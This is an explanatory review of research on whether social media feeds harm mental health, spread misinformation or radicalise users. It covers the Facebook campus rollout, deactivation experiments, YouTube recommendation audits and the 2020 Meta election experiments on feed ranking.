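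Facebook's campus rollout is also the closest example in this history to the staged release that defenders of iterative deployment recommend. Facebook started small and expanded step by step, which made the harm measurable. But the last survey wave in the data dates from spring 2008, and the analysis came out in 2022, when billions of people were using social media. A staged release produces evidence of harm only if someone collects the right measurements and compares them in time.

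Researchers have applied similar reasoning to the spread of fast internet. Haidt and Rausch describe studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened where broadband arrived, most of all among young people and especially girls and women. They found one study with the opposite result, covering the United States from 2000 to 2008, whose researchers attributed the improvement to a better local economy. Broadband also brought games and streaming video, so these studies are even less direct tests of the feed's effects.

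### Paying people to log off

Experiments can establish causes, but the large ones have studied adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid US adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among the 1,637 people analyzed, those who deactivated reported an improvement in wellbeing of about 0.09 standard deviations.

Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow repeated the exercise on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta. The academics had final authority over the analysis and the text. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over, who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that everyone in the study would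 experience deactivating. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined mood index | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD, nearly three times the average effect. That fits the public worry about Instagram and young women, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the age and sex groups fell just short of significance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained most, which was unexpected given the debate's focus on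 teenagers.

The sample was also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited completed the study. People willing to give up a platform for $25 a week may care less about it than others, or already suspect that it is bad for them. The experiment measured the effect of an extra five weeks away for individuals whose friends stayed, which could be a poor guide to the effect of a childhood spent on the platform.

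### Twenty-seven experiments and one average

Many smaller experiments have asked people, mostly students, to cut down on social media or quit, usually for a few weeks. The best-known meta-analysis of such experiments, published in 2024 by Stetson University psychologist Chris Ferguson, has been disputed since it appeared. Ferguson took a weighted average of 27 experiments and found a benefit of 0.088 SD from using less social media. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined Haidt's and Twenge's causal claims.

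Haidt and Rausch attacked the analysis in their newsletter, After Babel. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, a guest post by David Stein, shows that a small correction reverses the result. In one experiment, some participants spent 30 minutes on social media while others had to sit alone in a room and do nothing. The second group felt worse, and Ferguson counted this as a benefit of social media. Correcting that entry raises the average effect to 0.106, with a confidence interval that narrowly excludes zero. Correcting the other errors Stein alleges, and dropping two studies that did not meet Ferguson's own inclusion criteria, raises it to 0.146. Ferguson acknowledged mistakes in sample sizes and said he would publish corrections.

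In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues regrouped the same 27 studies by length of break. Haidt and Rausch report that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Haidt interprets the early dip as withdrawal, as with a drug, but missing one's friends would look much the same in the data.

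The critics' preferred number also has problems. When Stein keeps only the 11 experiments that measured depression or anxiety, the benefit rises to 0.26 SD, but he concedes that each study's figure averages several different outcomes and that the result is weak evidence. Ferguson's table lists an effect of 0.797 for one of the 11, a week-long break with 140 participants, while Allcott and colleagues put the same experiment at 0.47. *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* warns that any average near zero can conceal some interventions that help a lot and others that hurt.

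A newer preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), pools 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age. It estimates that restricting social media reduces depression by 0.22 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD, though results varied widely between studies. These effects are five to nine times as large as those Allcott and colleagues found in an experiment with more than four times as many people as all 35 combined.

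Age could explain part of the gap, since the young women in the Instagram experiment also gained more than the average participant. Study size probably explains some of it. By the standard formula, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD four times out of five takes about 4,400 people in each group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for how people felt at the start. The 35 experiments average about 205 participants each, which is enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.4 SD. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published, which raises the average. Participants also know that they have quit, and many will have read that quitting is good for them. Some of the earlier experiments relied on participants' own reports that they had stayed away, whereas Meta could check.

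### Is 0.06 a lot?

The effect measured in the election experiment is very small for one person. It would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

For a population it can be a lot. Suppose that a mood scale follows a bell curve and that the worst-off 10% of people are past a cut-off for concern, which lies 1.28 SD from the average. If everyone's mood gets worse by 0.06 SD, the cut-off is now only 1.22 SD away, and the share of people past it becomes

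$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 0.06) \approx 0.111$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The share rises from 10% to about 11.1%, or about 11,000 more people in every million. Unlike the earlier example of a diffuse harm, this one starts from a measured effect size.

The calculation is illustrative, because the experiment behind the 0.06 tested adults for a few weeks, its mood index has no clinical cut-off, and nobody knows whether the effect is the same for everyone. If one person in ten got worse by 0.6 SD and nobody else changed, the average would be the same, but the effect would put nearly 15,000 more people per million past the cut-off. The size of the effect is also disputed. A uniform shift of 0.22 SD, the preprint's figure for depression, would add about 44,000.

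A sceptic and a campaigner can therefore both quote the same study accurately, because the sceptic is describing the likely effect on one child and the campaigner the likely effect on a country. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* says that many scholars will call the campus study's effect of 0.09 SD trivial, but that it could do substantial harm across millions or billions of young users. Small average benefits, such as the comfort an isolated teenager finds online, also add up across millions. In a Pew Research Center survey, 74% of US teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, while 25% of girls and 14% of boys said it harmed their mental health.

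Haidt and Rausch also ask for a lower standard of proof. They want readers to decide as a civil jury would, on the balance of the evidence, because making teenagers wait until 16 would do little harm if the alarm is false, while ignoring a true alarm would be catastrophic. This argument is reasonable for policy if one accepts their estimate of what teenagers would lose, but it doesn't change the size of the effect. They treat whether social media is safe for a teenager today as a separate question from whether it caused the rise in mental illness after 2010, which they admit is harder to answer. The National Academies' conclusion was about changes across the population, so it does not contradict a finding that heavy use harms some girls.

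### Use, features and ranking

Some of the evidence does point to particular features. On the campuses that got Facebook early, the students who suffered most included those who lived off campus, had less money or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that their peers drank more. Braghieri and his co-authors infer that seeing other people's social lives led students to compare themselves unfavourably. Profiles and photographs can prompt such comparisons without any ranking.

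Other harms depend on who can contact whom. Haidt and Rausch count bullying, sexual approaches from adults, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images, among the direct harms of social media. They say no researcher disputes that these happen to millions of adolescents each year. Questions about mood over the past four weeks are a poor way to detect them. These harms usually occur through private messages and suggested friends, so a platform could reduce them by changing access or the interface without changing the ranking formula.

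Ranking contributes more directly when a feed keeps serving posts about self-harm or extreme dieting to a girl who has lingered on them. If that happens to a small number of vulnerable teenagers, average mental health will barely change. Survey data from Latin America also give some support to the suspicion that ranked feeds do harm. Helliwell and colleagues report that platforms built for communication are associated with greater happiness, and platforms driven by algorithmic selection with less happiness among heavy users. But the platforms also differ in how much they show video, influencers and strangers, and unhappy people may prefer one kind to the other.

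The deactivation experiments can't separate these explanations, because a person who deactivates Instagram loses the photographs, messages, like counts and ranking at once. Tracking software also showed that participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Much of it went to services such as TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted engagement. If engagement-based ranking were the main cause, these participants would have swapped one source of harm for another, and their mood might hardly have changed. The small Instagram effect is therefore weak evidence for or against ranking as a cause of harm.

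A proper test would keep teenagers on the same app with the same friends, randomly change the weights in the ranking formula for some of them, and measure depression and anxiety over many months. Meta and outside academics changed the ranking of adults' feeds during the 2020 election, mainly to study politics. There is almost no public evidence that isolates the effect of the ranking objective on teenagers. Platforms already vary their weights in routine A/B tests, so a company could run most of this experiment by adding a short questionnaire, with parents' consent, and keeping the groups on different weights for longer than usual. Because the experiment would change feeds for individual teenagers, it would still miss the effects of changing the formula for a whole school.

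## Did the feeds spread misinformation and radicalise people?

After Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election, many journalists and politicians blamed the result on false stories on social media. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans, had reached as many as 126 million people in the United States. Congress held hearings on whether Russia had used the platforms to change votes.

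In February 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that YouTube's recommendations often echoed a viewer's political bias "with more-extreme viewpoints". A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". On this account, which critics called a rabbit hole, recommendations become steadily more extreme, so that someone who starts with a factual video about flu vaccines ends up watching conspiracy theories about them. In a filter bubble, by contrast, the feed supplies more of what a viewer already agrees with but does not grow more extreme. In 2019 the New York Times profiled Caleb Cain, a young man who said YouTube had drawn him into the far right.

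The early evidence was mostly large totals and individual cases. Researchers have since tried to measure how many people saw this material, how they came to see it and whether it changed their minds.

### How much false news people saw

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in the Nature paper *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They criticise public debate for quoting large audience figures without the totals needed to put them in proportion. For example, a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden got 17 million views across several platforms in 2020. The Russian posts that reached 126 million Americans made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in Facebook's news feed. In early 2023 the twenty most viewed Facebook posts in the US had 776 million views in total, but accounted for only 0.04% of views on the platform.

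The review draws on three studies of exposure to websites that publish fake news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that such sites supplied 6.7% of the political links Twitter users saw during the 2016 campaign, and that 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposures. Andrew Guess and colleagues tracked Americans' browsing around the same election and found that 5.9% of visits to news sites went to untrustworthy ones. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of those visits. Jennifer Allen and colleagues, who also counted television, found that fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet. The 6.7% and 5.9% figures are better for judging how reliable political information was, and the 0.1% figure for judging how much attention the unreliable part received. All three are far below the public's estimate that 65% of the news on social media is misinformation.

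These studies mostly label whole websites, which overstates exposure when a disreputable site publishes a true story and understates it when a reputable outlet publishes a false one. Most also can't measure what people view inside phone apps, so they miss the memes and short videos that Altay conceded researchers know little about. Still, any undercount would have to be very large to bring 0.1% close to the public's estimate.

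The first alarming reports also relied on shares and comments, which outsiders could count. They needed data on views, which platforms rarely disclose. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook links in which fake news sites received 2.5% of all clicks, but 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. Shares are therefore a poor guide to what people read. This gap is also a reason to worry about ranking formulas that weight reshares heavily.

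None of this shows directly whether false stories swung the election. Researchers who studied the Russian accounts on Twitter found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An effect too small for such a study to detect could still decide a close election, so the claim that false stories swung it may be impossible to refute. But that claim began with the huge audience figures, which do not support it.

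### Where the audience for extremist videos came from

The first large study of YouTube seemed to confirm that the site led viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected 72 million comments from 349 channels for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They sorted the political channels into the "alt-right", which openly promotes white supremacist ideas, the "alt-lite", which flirts with those ideas but disowns them, and the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects. They then followed individual commenters from year to year.

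Of the people who commented only on the two milder groups' channels in 2017, about 12% went on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of the alt-right's commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels.

The comments showed that people had moved, but not what caused them to. The researchers also simulated a user who clicked on recommendations at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following recommended channels, this user came across an alt-right channel within five clicks about one time in 25. When the user followed recommended videos instead, this happened about one time in 2,000. The simulated user had no viewing history, so YouTube could not tailor its suggestions as it would for a real viewer.

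In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The regular far-right audience was about 0.05% of users and did not grow, although far-right channels' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. About 36% of views of far-right videos came straight after another YouTube video, and 41% came from a link on an outside website. For mainstream left-leaning channels, 40% of views followed another video, so far-right channels did not depend unusually on recommendations. Far-right videos were also no more common late in a viewing session, as they should have been if recommendations were gradually leading viewers to them. Viewers of far-right videos were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

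YouTube also personalises its homepage, where 8% of far-right views began. Adding those views brings the share that recommendations might explain to about 44%, so the algorithm could have had a substantial effect. The researchers could see only what people watched, not what YouTube had offered them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ribeiro and colleagues traced where the alt-right's audience had come from, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at viewers in general and asked who joined that audience. Because the audience is tiny, much of it can come from milder channels even if few of those channels' viewers join it.

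In 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the recommendations as well. Between July and December, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log the YouTube videos they watched and the suggestions beside them. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. The researchers also tracked a larger set of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The best known of these was Joe Rogan's. They defined a rabbit hole event by adding one condition at a time:

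| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most views of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one. Hostility to women, which a 2018 survey had measured for 851 of the participants, also predicted who watched. The researchers' model predicted that people with the lowest level of hostility would watch five seconds of extremist videos a week, and people with the highest would watch 51 minutes.

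Under the study's strict definition, someone who subscribed to an extremist channel after YouTube introduced them to it in 2017 counts as a willing viewer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures a lower bound. By 2020 YouTube had also changed its recommender to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

### What automated accounts found

Other researchers audited YouTube with sock puppets, which are fake accounts run by software. These audits can record every recommendation, but the researchers have to decide how the fake viewer behaves. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports that two earlier audits with untrained accounts found that 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. It argues that such accounts understate the problem because they have no viewing history from which the system can learn a viewer's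 tastes.

Training the accounts made less difference to the rabbit-hole effect than this argument suggests. Haroon and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, scored videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. As their most right-wing accounts followed recommendations, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79. On the far left it went from −0.75 to −0.79. These accounts were in something close to a filter bubble, with recommendations that matched their politics but barely grew more extreme. Audits have also reached different conclusions about which way YouTube's recommendations lean. Brown and colleagues had real people log into their own accounts and click through recommendations. They found a lean to the centre-right for all users, according to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Short-term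 exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used automated accounts with six political profiles and found a lean to the left.

Counting studies can make the case that feeds radicalised people look stronger than it is. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content. One of the seven showed that a viewer could get from an anti-extremism video to extremist material in two clicks. That is a serious flaw in a public health campaign, but it doesn't show how many people take that path.

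The most careful audit is *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). It used the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in that person's history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

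YouTube's top suggestions were milder than what its most partisan users chose. But those users' choices had included recommended videos too. The experiment compares a viewer who passively follows the suggestions with one who selects videos, so it can't show what the selective viewer would have watched without a recommender. It also takes users' tastes as given, so it doesn't test Russell's worry that feeds shape those tastes over the years.

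### Changing the recommendations

To find out whether recommendations change minds, researchers have to vary them for real people. Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose more videos from four suggestions at a time. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others the suggestions were evenly split. The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing people a sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level.

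In Liu and colleagues' experiments, slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The choice of first video did affect moderates, so the method could detect some persuasion. Because the researchers could make the suggestions more slanted than YouTube's own, the result is also some evidence about the period before 2019, which later audits can't examine. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

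A model with a different focus shows how rewarding engagement could favour the extremes even if nobody changes their mind. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a paper first released in October 2025, ranked news stories by popularity. When a reader clicks on a story, its popularity rises by

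$$\Delta p = (1 + \eta h)(1 - \lambda d)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the story and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the bonus for a like or share. $d$ is 1 if the reader belongs to a different political group (left, centre or right) from the person whose ranking the system is updating, and 0 otherwise. The personalisation setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where everyone's clicks count equally, to 1, where only clicks from that person's group count.

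The feedback comes from readers' habits, which the researchers measured in 432 people. Readers preferred stories from their own side. Each step up the list made a story about 9% more likely to get a click, so a story in the first of ten places was a little over twice as likely to get one as the same story in last place. Readers with strong views also liked or shared about half of the stories they opened, compared with 30–40% for the rest. If a click adds one point to a story's score and a like or share adds 100 more, a click from a reader who likes or shares half the time adds 51 points on average, and a click from one who does so 35% of the time adds 36. Strongly partisan readers therefore have more influence over which stories everyone in their group sees at the top.

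The researchers then ran the system live with 1,534 people and four contentious topics. With full personalisation and a bonus of 100, left- and right-leaning readers clicked strongly partisan stories from their own side about 20% more often than under a plain ranking by clicks. Centrist stories got 15–20% fewer clicks.

The experiment switched on both settings at once, so only the simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, each setting pushed reading towards the extremes, and personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The study also defines "extreme" more broadly than the YouTube studies do. It counts any outlet that the news site Ground News rates as left or right, as well as far left or far right, so the system mostly promoted partisan journalism. The study measured clicks rather than opinions. Combined with Liu and colleagues' result, it suggests that an engagement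 formula can easily change what people read, but that changing what they think takes more than brief exposure.

### What the averages leave out

David Rothschild, who co-wrote the Nature review, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it was "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites. The case made by the review's critics doesn't depend on such viewers. If the participants in Chen and colleagues' study represented about 250 million American adults, the 3% who had a rabbit hole event would correspond to some 7.5 million people in five months. Most of them may have watched only a single podcast. But a violent movement needs very few recruits, so the effect on the average viewer is a poor measure of the danger.

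The reviewers largely agree. They want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers, and they cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes. The effect of exposure on those people is less clear. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.28 between passive exposure to radical material online and measures of radicalisation, across seven studies. People who already hold radical views seek out such material, so the correlation can't show how much of the radicalisation the material caused. A team that plans to review the impact of far-right propaganda on its audiences published its protocol in November 2025.

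Another reply is that the studies looked for the wrong content. Berger (2024) objected that the review refutes "three very specific claims". *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that checking the accuracy of single posts misses the narratives they build up together.

In a 2024 study in Science, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand ran experiments to measure how much particular claims reduced people's willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on US Facebook users. Each view of a story that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more than a view of an unflagged one, but few people saw the flagged stories. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt, including accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reached so many people that their total predicted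 effect was 46 times as large. The study predicted changes in intentions and did not count actual vaccinations, and a report of a real death may be worth publishing even if it puts some readers off. Still, a platform could remove every provable falsehood and leave most of this effect in place. These results are compatible with the low exposure to fake news described in the Nature review, which Watts also co-wrote.

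Most of the data come from the United States. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist material, because platforms spend less on moderation there and their software handles many languages badly. Researchers have audited YouTube in other languages. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), for example, examines religiously intolerant videos in Arabic. But no study outside the West matches the American browsing studies.

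### Which claims survive

The evidence does not support the claim that fake news flooded the typical American's feed. Nor does it support the claim that YouTube routinely led ordinary viewers step by step to extremism, at least for desktop users in the US since 2016. Weaker versions of both claims hold up. YouTube gave a small, committed audience more of the content it was already seeking, and misleading stories in mainstream outlets may have put many people off vaccination. Ranking by engagement can also shift what people read towards partisan sources.

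Nobody outside the company has tested what YouTube's recommender offered individual viewers before 2019, when the accusations were at their height. The browsing records from those years show what people watched, and Chen and colleagues began logging recommendations only in July 2020, about eighteen months after YouTube announced its changes. Cain's story could be typical of a few thousand people or of a few hundred thousand. If the old recommender radicalised them, YouTube corrected a real harm before any outsider could measure it, which would partly support gradual release. If it did not, the company may have been responding to bad publicity. A developer that wants its corrections to count as evidence would have to keep the old version, and the records of what it showed people, for outsiders to examine.

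## What the 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram could and could not show

The researchers who tested YouTube's recommender had to work from outside the company, but in 2020 Meta let academics change the ranking itself. Members of its research staff approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who brought in 15 more academics. Together they ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users around the presidential election. The changes greatly altered what people saw but hardly affected their political attitudes, according to the first results, published in Science and Nature in July 2023.

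People who think the alarm about feeds was overblown often cite these experiments, which critics of Meta have attacked. The results are solid, and most of the argument is about what they apply to.

### Four changes to the feed

For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others on the default ranking. About 40,000 volunteers took part, according to Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. The figures in University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* show how much the newest-first feed changed. Participants on the default feed spent 73% more time a day on the platforms than the average US user, while those on the newest-first feed spent only 37% more, which works out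 as a fall of about a fifth. (Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives a fall of 73%, apparently a misreading of the same comparison.)

On Facebook, the newest-first feed contained 43% less uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. It had no significant effect on how far apart people stood on policy, their political knowledge, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

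A second experiment, which drew on a pool of 193,880 consenting participants, removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by about 31%. Polarisation did not change significantly, but these users knew less about the news, because reshares also carry much reliable reporting. A platform that stopped rewarding reshares might therefore reduce its users' knowledge of the news as well as their exposure to untrustworthy sources.

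The third experiment tested whether echo chambers polarize people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what all active adult US users saw. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

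In an experiment with 23,377 users, the team then demoted everything from like-minded sources in the feeds of about half of them from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded content fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Most of what replaced it came from politically mixed sources, and participants engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates lay within 0.03 SD of zero, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures.

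The fourth experiment paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and found small gains in mood. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports its political results. People who left either platform took part in politics less, with most of the drop in online activity. Those who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but the difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero.

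### One person's feed or everyone's

All four experiments were individual-level tests. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the average outcome for people whose own feed is of type $a$ while everyone else's is of type $b$. Then

$$\text{individual-level effect} = Y(\text{new}, \text{old}) - Y(\text{old}, \text{old})$$

$$\text{system-level effect} = Y(\text{new}, \text{new}) - Y(\text{old}, \text{old})$$

The effect of changing everyone's feed differs from the effect of changing only one person's feed by $Y(\text{new}, \text{new}) - Y(\text{new}, \text{old})$, where the first argument is the person's own feed and the second is everyone else's. This difference is the effect on a person of changing other people's feeds, which individual-level tests leave out by design.

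Ranking's influence on what people write can account for the larger part of its effect on users. In an invented example, people have learned that hostile posts do well under engagement ranking, so 20 of every 100 posts on a platform are hostile. The ranking then slightly raises the share users see, to 21 in 100. Suppose each hostile post per 100 seen adds 0.25 points to a user's hostility towards the other party, on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

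| Whose feed changes to newest-first | Hostile posts per 100 written | Hostile posts per 100 in the user's feed | User's hostility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 20 | 21 | 50 |
| Only this user's | 20 | 20 | 49.75 |
| Everyone's | 5 | 5 | 46 |

Changing one user's feed lowers that user's hostility by a quarter of a point, or about 0.01 SD, which even a very large study would report as no effect. An experimenter who compared the first two rows would therefore conclude that ranking hardly matters. But changing everyone's feed lowers hostility by 4 points, or 0.2 SD, because hostile posts no longer reach more people than other posts and writers mostly stop producing them.

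The drop from 20 hostile posts to 5 is an assumption. If every feed showed the newest posts first, people who wanted attention would post more often, and the result might instead be worse than the ranked feed. The 2020 experiments provide very little evidence about either possibility. Allcott and colleagues list such "general equilibrium" effects, including changes in what news outlets cover, among their study's limitations. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes the same point about the newest-first experiment, since ranking may shape attitudes by changing what people write. The platforms' routine A/B tests have the same limit.

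### Old users and a short autumn

Facebook had been ranking its feed for about a decade by 2020, so participants had already experienced whatever effects ranking has. Switching it off for three months tests whether those effects wear off in that time. Similarly, a trial in which lifelong smokers stopped for three months would reveal little about what smoking had already done to their lungs. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the effects of earlier use, or effects that build up over years. They found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently, which is mildly reassuring, but even these users had chosen friends and groups while the ranking was running.

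The three months were also unusual because opinions are hard to change in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign, when people hear about politics from many sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7%. This may explain the null results, as believers in the moral-panic reading would expect, because if feeds contain little politics, even a drastic change to them alters only a small part of what people hear. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know whether the change was too brief, came too late in the platforms' history, or mattered little because people have other sources of information.

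The experiments also tested a limited set of changes. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, and they note that adding more might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them. Participants with a newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm affected them indirectly. The people who took part were also not typical users. Only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation to the project consented, and participants in the like-minded test used Facebook more than average, though the researchers weighted their attitude results to allow for this.

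As with the Russian posts of 2016, an effect too small to detect could still matter in a close election. Nyhan and colleagues planned their sample to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, and Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than one point each. Nothing in the data suggests that ranking shifted those votes.

### The emergency measures

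A separate problem is that the control group's feeds changed partway through the experiment. After election day, Facebook introduced temporary ranking measures to slow false claims of voter fraud. The control group got whatever ranking Facebook was running, so its feeds showed less misinformation than usual.

In a letter to Science in September 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued that the paper on the newest-first feed had not taken the measures into account, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from misinformation. Guess and his co-authors defended the paper in a reply, saying that it described the feeds as they ran during the study.

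The letter most weakens the finding that the newest-first feed contained 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The emergency measures may account for some of that gap, which could have been smaller or even reversed in an ordinary year. The letter weakens the null result on attitudes less, because the extra misinformation could have hidden a benefit of the newest-first feed only if it affected attitudes itself, and other studies have found such effects hard to detect. Still, a comparison with a platform's "normal" feed has a clear meaning only if the platform doesn't change that feed during the study.

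### Meta's part in the research

Under the agreement, Meta could reject a study design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy, and it could not block publication. The academics kept the final say and registered their plans before they saw the data. They took no pay from Meta, but the company did cover the research costs, including participants' fees, as Allcott and colleagues (2025) state in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project. Their experiment removed political advertisements from people's feeds and also found no effect on attitudes.

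The project appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison as an observer to judge how independent it was. His assessment appeared in Science as "Independence by permission", and Iyer quotes his conclusion that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner was concerned that Meta's staff knew the systems, had the data and shaped the project's questions and workflow, so outsiders could analyse only what the company had made possible. He did not accuse anyone of distorting the results, and he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking".

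The experiment compared engagement ranking with an unranked, newest-first feed, so it could not show how a ranked feed with different weights would have performed. The newest-first feed was a fair idea to test, since Frances Haugen had promoted it. But Tech Policy Press's *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that such a feed never appears as a serious option in the internal documents she released, because each user has too many available posts to make sense of without ranking.

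### Tests without the platform's help

Other researchers have since changed people's feeds without asking the platform. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) took advantage of X letting users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first feed, so the researchers could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

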